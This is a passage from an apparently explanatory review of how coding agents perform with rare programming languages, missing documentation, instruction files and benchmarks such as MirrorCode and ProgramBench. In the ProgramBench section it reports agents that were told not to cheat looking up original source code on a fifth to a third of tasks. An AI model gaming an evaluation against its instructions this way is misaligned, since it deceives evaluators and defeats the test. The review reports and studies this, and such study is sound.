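| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice did little because Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini mostly lacked working parts, and telling them to build such parts did not enable them to do so. Python programmers rarely face this problem because Python already comes with functions for reading and printing numbers. A large public record thus includes code to use directly as well as text to learn from, and the library substituted for some of that code. Haiku 4.5 could not combine even ready-made parts. It also did not improve when allowed to run more programs, whereas Opus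 4.6 improved steadily as the limit rose.

### Rare or just awkward

All five languages are rare, but their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, so a low score could come from either property. The next table compares each language's public record with the scores. The second column counts GitHub repositories (public code projects) that their owners labelled with the language's name. This undercounts the code but gives an idea of the proportions.

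| Language | Labelled repositories | Best score in the first study | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | Opus 4.6 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | – | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% | 15% | 80% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1% | – | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% | 70% | 88% |

Once the agents had tools, the awkwardness of a language seems to have mattered much more than its rarity, at least among languages this rare. Brainfuck has the most public code of the rare languages, with over 180 times as many repositories as Shakespeare, but five of the six agents did better in Shakespeare. All six did at least as well in Whitespace as in any other language.

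In an appendix, Sharma and Chopra reply to the objection that the problems may be too hard. They point out that AI has solved Olympiad mathematics problems and found new algorithms, and that models do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. They also cite a mathematical test on which scores fell gradually as the problems became deeper. This is good evidence that difficulty alone does not push a model's score down to a few per cent, but none of it comes from comparing two equally awkward languages with different amounts of public code. The paper's main text even describes the deliberately exotic syntax as more important than the lack of training data. Sharma and Chopra concede that proof would require something like training models on different amounts of an invented language while holding its complexity constant.

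### Ordinary languages with little public code

Languages designed for normal work avoid most of this problem. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, on the same 736 short problems in nine such languages. These models are now old, and they had to answer in one attempt without running any code.

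| Languages | Public repositories for each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | About 20 million | 79% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,000 to 981,000 | 62% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900 and 400 | 9% |

From the first group to the second, the public record shrinks by a factor of about 20 to 1,000, but the score drops by only 17 percentage points. It drops by another 53 points in the last group. This fits the expectation from scaling laws that a modest record is much better than none and a huge one adds little more. But the amount of code isn't the only factor. Although R has almost twice as many repositories as Lua, the models usually did better in Lua, perhaps because it looks more like Python.

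Giagnorio and colleagues also came close to the controlled test that Sharma and Chopra asked for. They further trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, on public Gleam or MoonBit code and the languages' official documentation, after removing files that overlapped with the test problems. The added training data came to only 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. They then restored the model's ability to follow instructions by adding the difference in weights between its ordinary and instruction-following versions.

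On the 227 hardest problems, the score rose from 0.4% to 26% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 33% in MoonBit. The original model scored 32% on the same problems in Haskell, which has many times more public code. The problems and the languages had not changed, so the extra text almost certainly caused most of the gain. This directly supports the weak form of the claim, as far as it concerns the public record.

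Giagnorio and colleagues found that adding passages from the official documentation to the prompt helped much less. GPT-4o's score on the hardest problems rose from 1% to 2% in Gleam and from 1% to 6% in MoonBit. In later experiments with stronger models, supplied documentation looked more useful, especially when the model could also run its code.

*Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 45 of 50 exercises in Python and 35 of 47 in the less common language Erlang, but only 22 of 56 in Idris. Idris has about 2,300 public repositories and unusually strict rules about how the parts of a program fit together. Giving GPT-5 a reference manual raised the Idris total from 22 to 34. Giving it up to 20 rounds of compiler messages and failed tests instead raised the total from 22 to 54. The researchers retried only the problems that GPT-5 had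 failed, so some of each gain comes from the second chance. The tests that guided the revisions also appear to be much the same as those used to score the exercises.

Two other studies used Cangjie, a language for Huawei's HarmonyOS that appeared in 2024. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 248 tasks translated from Python into Cangjie. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 155 such tasks and let models search the official manual and run code for up to 15 turns. The table combines these results with those for Idris.

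| Model and language | Unaided | With documentation | With running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Idris | 39% | 61% | 96% |
| GPT-5, Cangjie | 5% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cangjie | 45% | 66% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max, Cangjie | 8% | 53% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Cangjie | 3% | 47% | 63% |

The studies used different methods, so the rows cannot be used to rank the models. In every row, though, giving the model documentation recovers much of the performance lost to the lack of public material, and letting it run code recovers more. Shen and colleagues also removed Qwen3-Max's tools one at a time. Its score fell from 74% to 54% when it could not run code, and by the same amount when it could browse the manual but not search it by meaning.

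The models' errors partly explain why a little help improves their results so much. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 84% of the failures without help came from syntax borrowed from other languages. For example, a model would write a condition as in Python, without the brackets that Cangjie requires, and the compiler would reject the whole program. A 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax raised GPT-5's score from 5% to 50%. Automatic searches of the full manual raised it only to 26%, and searches of more than 60,000 pieces of Cangjie code to 34%. Apparently, the models could already work out how to solve most of the problems, and the basic rules of the language helped them more than further examples did.

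Shen and colleagues' results on repairing programs suggest the same thing. DeepSeek-V3.2 could write only 3% of the programs from a description, but it fixed 56% of faulty ones without any documentation. A faulty program already shows what correct Cangjie syntax looks like, but fixing one mistake is also easier than writing a program from scratch.

### Private libraries and changed interfaces

Private libraries are a more common problem for companies than new languages. The syntax is familiar, but the function names and examples of their use are not public. The small models that invented most of their calls to Huawei's internal functions had this problem.

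Documentation can supply the missing function names, but a model may still not know how to use the functions together. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) argues that earlier research paid too little attention to this difficulty. *Learning from Execution* (2026) attributes it to the fact that most systems look up documentation again for each task, so the model doesn't carry over what it learned about the library. It proposes saving what a model learns when its code succeeds or fails and using it in later tasks. The strongest agents did something similar in Brainfuck when they kept their helper functions from one problem to the next.

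A library can also change after a model's training cutoff. The public record is then large but partly out of date, and the model may write a call that worked for years and no longer does. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) calls this a knowledge conflict. Familiarity can therefore do harm, and the Cangjie experiments measured a similar effect. With the syntax summary, GPT-5 solved 64% of the single-function tasks from a written description. When Cheng and colleagues also gave it a correct Python solution, it solved only 45%, because it copied Python habits that Cangjie does not allow. Agents that could run and correct their code mostly benefited from the Python solution.

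Researchers have begun to build tests for libraries that have changed. *LibEvoBench* (2026) removes a function call from a real project that depends on a known version of a library, and the model must restore it. Some prompts state the version and others don't, which shows whether a model can adjust its answer to the version or just writes the most familiar call. Another part of the test requires the model to recall a function's exact inputs in a given version without seeing any code or documentation.

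*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs a model's program with both an older and a newer version of the library. This is stricter than checking whether the call looks right, since a function can keep its name but behave differently. However, the researchers discarded every task in which the program worked with both versions. Scores on the remaining tasks are useful for comparing methods, but they would greatly overstate how often library changes break code in practice.

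### What a missing public record costs

These experiments count against the strong form of the claim, at least for unfamiliar tools. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every problem in languages with almost no public code. But all the problems had answers that could be checked, and most of the successful models had a manual or an interpreter to learn from. A rare tool with neither would be much harder to use, and the scores of unaided models suggest that most models would fail.

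When an agent can make up for a missing record, doing so takes more computation. On the single-function tasks in Cangjie, GPT-5 solved 85% as an agent, using about 390,000 tokens per task. One attempt with the syntax summary used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Ten such attempts used about an eighth as many tokens as the agent, and at least one was correct for 96% of the tasks. Making several attempts works only for tasks where the answers can be checked.

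An unfamiliar language may also lower an agent's success rate more when the program is larger. The same agent solved only 32% of the Cangjie tasks that asked for a class, a group of functions that work on shared data. Most of these experiments used exercises that fit on a page, but the benchmark MirrorCode compares the languages Go and Ada on entire programs.

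## Experiments that add or remove documentation

Most programmers work on existing programs in common languages. An agent can already write code in these languages, so a manual like the one that helped with Cangjie would add little. A team can instead give the agent documentation about the program itself: what its parts do, how to run its tests, and what rules new code has to follow.

To measure whether documentation helps, researchers give an agent the same task and tests with and without it. Any difference in success comes from the documentation or from chance, since an agent can fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. This method measures only the effect of supplied documentation, so it can't show how a model would do on a subject with no public record.

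### With and without the source code

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, took 11 files from SymPy, a public Python library for algebra. Each file had a reported bug and a set of tests that a correct repair must pass. The researchers removed the faulty file and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite it from scratch, three times in each condition. With only the bug report, the model passed an average of 8% of the tests. This rose to 21% with a description of the missing file that an AI model had written from a simple prompt, and to 71% with a description written from a better prompt.

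The better prompt came from an automatic search. One model described a file, another rebuilt the file from the description alone, and the search kept the prompts whose descriptions let the rebuilt file pass more tests. This prompt required every import, the exact value of every constant and the exact conditions for every error. A description this detailed is almost a translation of the code into English. Gemini had probably seen some version of SymPy's code in training but could not rebuild the files from memory, so even a large public record did not replace the missing text.

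Agents can normally read the source code, and in that setting the descriptions did not help. Arman and Molybog compared four sets of bug reports, counting only tasks for which the agent produced a usable change in every condition:

| Tasks | Model | Bug report only | With a short description | With a full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 involving several files | Qwen 3.6 | 14 solved | – | 11 |
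| 15 from the web framework Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 32 from Django, in another benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 16 | – |
| 58 from several projects | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33 | 29 | – |

In the last row, six tasks had different outcomes with and without the short description. The agent solved one of them only with the description and five only without it. If the description had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the result is too weak to show that descriptions do harm. The full descriptions did seem to cause one kind of mistake, in which the agent rewrote a whole file that needed only a small repair.

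The researchers could also have missed a small benefit. To check that their set-up could detect one, they gave the agent notes from earlier, related tasks, a kind of help that the benchmark's makers had found useful. The agent then solved 15 of 29 tasks instead of 14, a difference too small to show whether the set-up could detect a benefit. The largest comparison also used an inexpensive model and descriptions of only about 80 words.

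### A rule that exists only in the text

Arman and Molybog got a very different result when the text contained information missing from the code. They wrote three small programs for this experiment, one of which controls who can access what. Its existing function applies the first matching rule in a list. The intended policy is to apply the matching rule with the highest priority and, if two rules have equal priority, to choose one that denies access over one that allows it.

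Suppose the list first allows all staff to open a folder and then, at equal priority, bars temporary staff. The existing function would let a temporary employee in, but the intended policy would keep them out. Only the description stated this policy, and nobody could infer it from the program's behavior.

The task was to add a function that followed the intended policy regardless of the list's order. The researchers used Gemini Flash-lite, a weak model, so that success would depend on the information it had. It failed all three attempts with the code alone and succeeded in all three when it also had the description. The results were the same for the other two programs. When a description repeated what the model could read in the code, the model succeeded all three times with or without it.

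A stronger model might guess the policy, because many access systems let a refusal override a permission, but it would still be guessing what this program's owners wanted. A tool that writes documentation from code has the same problem. The researchers ran one called OpenWiki on the access program, and it correctly reported that the program takes the rules in order and ignores priority, which is the opposite of the policy. With that documentation, the model failed four times out of four, as it did without documentation. It succeeded four times out of four with the handwritten description.

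The experiment is tiny, and the researchers designed the programs so that the text would be necessary, so it shows how much a missing intention can matter but not how often real programs depend on one. Documentation that states an intention can decide whether an agent succeeds, while documentation that only repeats the code saves the agent some reading at best.

### Questions about existing code

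A larger experiment, *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), tested understanding instead of repair. It asked four models questions about ten well-known Python projects. An agent could answer 528 of the questions, such as where a program handles a certain request, from the code. The reference answers to another 100 came only from the documentation.

Each model answered in three conditions: without access to the project, with the code but no documentation, and with both. The researchers removed the documentation by deleting manuals, comments and the explanatory text inside functions. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for accuracy, completeness and how specifically it referred to the code.

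| Questions | No access to the project | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that need documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Documentation raised scores by 0.071 on the questions that needed it and by less than 0.01 on the others. The gain looks small partly because the agents already scored close to the maximum. With the code alone, they fell 0.140 short of it on the questions that needed documentation, and documentation recovered about half of that. Most of the gain was in completeness, because the manuals contained warnings and reasons that the agents left out when they had only the code.

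Results from these projects probably understate how much documentation helps elsewhere. The models scored 0.629 on the first set without seeing the project, so they must have remembered a good deal about it from training, which they could not do with a company's private program. The code also kept its function names, and a name like `validate_email_format` is a short piece of documentation. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing such names with meaningless ones to measure how much the originals help. The scoring also has weaknesses, because no person checked the judge's scores and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, wrote the questions and reference answers.

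### Instruction files for agents

Many teams now write documentation specifically for agents, in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder. The agent usually loads this file at the start of every session. It typically gives the commands for building and testing the program, the team's coding rules and the project's layout. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file.

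*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried every task once with no file, once with a file its own model had generated, and once with the developers' file. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | No file | AI-written file | Developers' file |
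|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points and the AI-written files lowered it by about 2. Either change could easily be due to chance. Costs rose more clearly, by roughly a fifth. On 300 further tasks from popular projects, AI-written files again left success almost unchanged and raised costs by 20%.

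The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But the project overviews did not help them find the right files sooner. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, the AI-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points. The model wrote those files before the deletion, so they may have preserved some of the deleted information.

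In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) tested newer models on 17 tasks from three projects and also found no clear effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. Khatri calculated that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

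Khatri also examined four near-misses and concluded that the agent had lacked skill rather than facts. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. This could also mean that the agent did not know what the requester intended. If the request did not say when to renew the token, one more sentence saying so might have been enough, but a general guide to the project would rarely include it.

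The evidence on whether documentation reduces agents' effort is mixed. Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, report that agents with a file finished in 20% less time and wrote 20% fewer tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs, so the effect may depend on what a file contains. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent can't tell from reading the code. With the warning in its context, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner, though this comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

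The choice of rules may matter less than the people who write them expect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected. Only explicit prohibitions helped on their own.

### Text that says what the program should do

General guides to a project produced little or no gain, but text about the particular task sometimes produced a large one. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the bug reports in an older benchmark as clear, detailed descriptions of the expected behaviour. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that rewrote the reports was given the correct repairs and told not to reveal them, but leaked hints may explain part of the gain. The researchers had also prepared the 138 newer tasks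 in this way, which left less for the instruction files to add.

In *SWE-Bench 5G*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on programs that manage mobile phone networks. Official standards specify how these programs must behave, for example which parts of a message are optional. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same 50 bugs with and without a summary of the relevant standard, about 350 tokens long. Of the 30 ordinary bugs, such as crashes over a missing value, it solved 10 either way. Of the 20 bugs that depended on the standard, it solved two without the summary and five with it.

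This pattern fits the distinction between repeating the code and stating an intention, but it rests on only three additional repairs. Even if the summary made no result worse, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. In addition, many of the benchmark's tests check the repaired code for an expected piece of text without running it, so they could reject a correct repair written differently.

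In *Doc2Feat-Bench*, which first appeared in 2025 as NoCode-bench, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 634 cases in which developers had added a feature to a Python project and updated its public manual. The agent receives the change to the manual as its whole request and has to write the code. On the 114 tasks that people had checked, the best of eight models from 2024 and 2025 solved 43, or 37.7%. With the same agent software, that model solved 69.6% of tasks on a benchmark of bug reports from similar projects.

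The features were also much bigger jobs than the bug fixes, so the comparison doesn't show that manuals are worse requests than bug reports. The developers' own solutions changed 179 lines on average, compared with 14 for the checked bug reports. The best model solved 52% of the tasks that affected a single file and 21% of the others. Some of the manuals were also too brief to serve as specifications. One entry, which the checkers removed, said only that a grouping method now accepted "None" as the number of groups, without explaining what the method should do in that case.

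### Why it is not enough to watch agents read

Records of real use show what agents read, but not whether it helps them. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 sessions of developers working with agents and 33,097 sets of changes agents submitted to public projects. In the sessions, agents opened, searched or edited documentation 3,033 times. Instruction files and the agents' own notes accounted for 60.5% of these actions, while reference manuals for functions accounted for only 1.3%.

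It is hard to tell from such data whether reading documentation helps. Agents may read more when a task is difficult, which would make reading look useless. Or they may read mainly when they expect to find an answer, which would make it look more useful than it is. After a failure, agents turned first to documentation in 109 of 2,034 cases. Gao and Chen could determine the outcome of only 11 of these, and the agent had solved the problem in seven. When agents tried again without doing anything else first, they solved 48 of 192. The higher rate after reading may mean that documentation helps, or that agents consulted it for problems with a documented solution, and nobody can replay the sessions without the documents to find out which.

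The result also depends on the statistical method. Agents edited code within three steps of consulting a document 23.2% of the time, compared with 22.1% at other moments. After Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work and other differences, the odds of an edit were about a third higher after consulting a document. Even a firm link would show only that reading documents leads to edits, which could be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that evidence that an agent read and followed an instruction file proves only that the agent received the text, and that showing a benefit requires measuring results and costs. For example, the agents that followed the instruction to use uv did not solve more tasks.

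Gao and Chen found that when agents changed code and documentation at different times, they changed the code first in 82.5% of cases. Documentation that an agent writes afterward, from the code, will probably repeat the code, as OpenWiki's account of the access program did.

### Does AI punish undocumented systems?

When Zhang and colleagues removed the comments and manuals from ten projects, agents understood the code almost as well as before. Instruction files made little difference to agents' success, and Arman and Molybog detected no effect from descriptions of readable files. Lattner's claim that AI systems do worse on undocumented code is therefore too broad if it covers every kind of missing text.

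The evidence for the claim is much stronger when the missing information is the intent behind the code. The access program had clear code but no statement of its policy, and the agent failed every time. The part of Lattner's advice to engineers that the experiments support best is to make design intent explicit. This also takes less work than full documentation, because a team only needs to write down what a careful reader could not learn from the code.

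Most of these experiments used public Python projects with tests and sensible names, which give an agent plenty of information besides the documentation. Missing documentation could hurt an agent's performance far more on a tangled private program. The repair experiments also stopped once the tests passed, so they could not detect when an agent solved the task but ignored the program's design, which Lattner would presumably also count as a problem.

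Lattner's claim that AI amplifies well-structured knowledge seems to apply to outdated knowledge too. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files asked for one convention while the existing code used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices, even when they had noticed the conflict. The researchers then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to give precedence to the existing code. With that sentence, the agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, up from 4.2%, and passed 100% of the tests, up from 89.4%.

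## Benchmarks: rebuilding known programs and changing unfamiliar ones

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. The experiments with Cangjie and SymPy changed one thing and kept the rest the same, which is the best way to identify a cause but is practical mainly for small tasks. A benchmark can include entire programs, so it shows how agents do on work of a realistic size, and researchers can run many models on it under the same conditions. But benchmarks differ from one another in many ways, so if agents score higher on one than on another, the reason could be documentation, the length of the tasks, the budget, the scoring or how the makers chose the tasks.

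### When the answer is in the training data

Many benchmark tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen their solutions in training. This contamination is a particular problem for the claim about documentation, because the model may have memorised the answer to a task with a large public record. If a model has memorised the answers to half of a benchmark and solves 60% of the other half, its score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%, which overstates its ability on new tasks by 20 percentage points.

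It doesn't matter to someone who wants an ordinary login whether the model writes it from memory. Memorized solutions make a benchmark score misleading only for people who use it to predict how the model will do on work whose solution isn't public, which includes most changes to a company's own software.

The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It became the industry's standard test of coding agents. It contains 500 tasks that people selected from the 2,294 in an older benchmark, all from 12 public Python projects. For each task, the agent receives a bug report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the bug. The agent's code has to pass the tests that came with the developers' fix. The fix, the tests and the discussion are all online.

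OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing contamination and flawed tests (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). According to the summary in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), the audit behind this decision found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems. It also found that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. The audit covered little more than a quarter of the benchmark, so the overall share of faulty problems could differ.

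These two defects make each other worse. Suppose a test calls a new function by the name the developers chose, but the bug report doesn't mention that name. An agent that writes a correct repair under another name fails, while an agent that remembers the original repair passes. On such a task, the benchmark measures memory almost exclusively. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

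It is hard to say how much of a score comes from memory, because a model that reproduces a repair word for word may have memorised it, but some repairs are so predictable that a good programmer would write the same line. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) therefore compared the benchmark with similar code from elsewhere. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, it found that models reproduced the benchmark's repairs far more often.

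Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized*, estimated what they call the memorisation advantage, the gap in performance between inputs a model has probably seen and inputs it probably hasn't. They altered the inputs and measured how sensitive eight open models were to the changes, using 19 benchmarks for writing, understanding and repairing code and for finding security flaws. The sensitivity varied widely between models and between tasks, so subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct for contamination. Searching for copied text can also miss memorisation, because a model can reproduce the logic of a program it remembers with different names and a different layout.

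### MirrorCode: a complete specification of a public program

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI launched MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with METR. An AI agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include small Unix tools, interpreters for programming languages, and software for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. All run from the command line, so a user types a command and the program prints its answer as text.

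The agent receives the program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can run this copy on any input and see exactly what it prints. It also receives example tests and a tool that scores its work against them, which it can use any number of times. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download a library that already does the job.

For the final score, the software copies the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program. Otherwise the agent could submit a few lines that call the original. The software then runs hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average the agent has not seen 34% of them. If it could see them all, it could store the expected answers in a table instead of writing a real program. The agent solves the task only if its program's output matches the original's exactly in every test. To check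 these precautions, Epoch AI instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

In the most striking result from Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and $251 to rebuild gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 didn't strictly solve the task, because even its best version failed one of 2,001 tests, an unusual case in a command for changing date annotations, but that version is a working replacement for most purposes.

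At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, The Decoder reported in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode task*. Every model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, which generates identification codes, but none completed a large one. One attempt at a large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Unsuccessful attempts still usually passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the best models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and stronger models than Opus 4.7 have come out since.

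These programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild some that did. If the screen works, memorising a program seems neither necessary nor sufficient for rebuilding it, though Epoch AI does not rule out that memory helped. A model that knows how bioinformatics tools usually work would also have an advantage on gotree, even if it remembered none of gotree's code, and that general knowledge comes from the public record too.

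Comparing results across programming languages could show how much the record matters. Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses the 15 medium and large programs, and agents generally write each one in both Go, which is popular, and Ada, which has much less public code. The original program, documentation and tests stay the same, so a lower success rate in Ada would show how much the smaller record reduces performance on an entire program. However, the leaderboard score averages the two languages, so a model that solved every task in Go and none in Ada would score 50%, the same as one that solved half the tasks in each.

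The leaderboard also allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. The launch scores come from all 25 programs and up to six languages, mostly with a budget of 1 billion tokens, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

### Why the same model solved nothing on ProgramBench

A month before MirrorCode's launch, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) reported much worse results in *ProgramBench*, where agents also had to rebuild programs from documentation and a copy they could run but not read. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any of the 200 programs. The best model, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of the programs, though it solved more than half of MirrorCode.

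| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Original program to run | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Language of the new program | Set by the task | The agent's choice |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens for small and medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and six hours |
| Needed to solve a task | Every test | Every test |
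| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% solved | 0% solved |

One explanation is that ProgramBench withholds the tests, which makes the program's required behaviour much harder to discover. Both benchmarks still specify that behaviour completely. In ProgramBench, as Yang and colleagues point out, the agent can discover any behaviour the tests require by running the same command on the original program. But the agent has to think of the command, and a program with 20 on/off options has more than a million combinations of settings. MirrorCode's example tests show the agent which combinations matter, whereas a ProgramBench agent has to guess.

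Undocumented commands are a more serious problem. An AI agent wrote ProgramBench's tests with access to the source code, so it could test commands that the documentation never mentions. An agent without the source would have no reason to try those commands. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no such test. Critics have since pointed to two undocumented commands in the tests for seqtk, a program that handles genetic sequences. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 replacement tasks with extra fairness checks, also describes the documentation as only part of the specification.

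Unfair tests can't explain the whole result, though. A single unfair test makes it practically impossible to pass every test, but an agent could still pass 95% of them unless more than one in twenty were unfair. Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on only six of the 200 programs. At least one task was also possible to complete. Within a week of the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had solved it at two settings for how long the model reasons, once in C and once in Python.

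The requirement to pass every test is strict, but it doesn't explain the difference either. ProgramBench has a median of 770 tests per program. If a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 less than once in 2,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it would do so 46% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because one mistake often causes several failures. MirrorCode has the same rule and about as many tests, yet agents that failed there still came much closer to a complete program.

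More time alone would not have changed most of the ProgramBench attempts, even though Opus 4.7 spent an average of only $3.81 on each task, compared with $251 on gotree. Agents ended 98.1% of the ProgramBench attempts themselves before reaching a limit, generally because they treated the program as finished or had no other approach to try. GPT-5.4 used an average of 16 model calls per program and typically wrote 96% of its code in one step.

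Visible tests might have changed that. A list of 40 failed tests would show an agent that its work is unfinished and where to look, which gives it a reason to use a large budget. This fits Greenblatt's account, in which agents complete long projects by catching and fixing their own mistakes. To confirm it, researchers would have to give agents the same ProgramBench tasks with and without the tests, which Yang and colleagues did not do. The choice of programs may also matter, since ProgramBench includes very large ones such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. But its median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, so size can't be the only reason.

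A large public record was clearly not enough for the models to rebuild a program. Almost every programmer has used something built on SQLite, FFmpeg or PHP, and the source code of all three is public. Yet the models did best on simple tools such as gron, which prepares data files for searching, and came nowhere near rebuilding FFmpeg or PHP. Ranking these programs by how much people have written about them would give close to the reverse of the order in which the models succeeded.

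Yang and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were reproducing the original code from memory. When they required solutions in a different programming language from the original, scores fell for two Claude Opus models, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the rest. If the models had depended on remembered code, most of their scores should have fallen. In the standard setup, even solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests differed considerably from the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines instead of 3,068 and 3 files instead of 15.

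Copying became a problem when agents had internet access. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with four models and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are uncertain. The results still show that public source code can help an agent that looks it up during a task, apart from any help it gives through training. A company whose program has no public source code would not get that help.

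### Short requests in large projects

Engineers more often change an existing program than rebuild one, and they usually work from a brief request. ExpertCrowd-SWE tests this kind of work. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers, wrote 100 tasks for 87 projects in 11 programming languages. A typical request is 148 words long, and the task writer's solution changes 471 lines of code in four or five files. The task writers never published their solutions and could not choose bugs that already had a public fix. Vrdoljak and colleagues also compared the tasks with almost 500,000 others from 93 public benchmarks and found no duplicates.

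Each task has a list of weighted requirements, and an agent receives partial credit for meeting some of them. Failing an essential requirement caps the score below 100%. On 14 tasks, breaking a basic rule, such as the rule against changing the project's existing tests, reduces the score to zero. Seven models tried each task five times in October 2026.

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit on all five attempts |
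|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1 |
| Three others | 32% to 34% | 1% to 3% | 0 |

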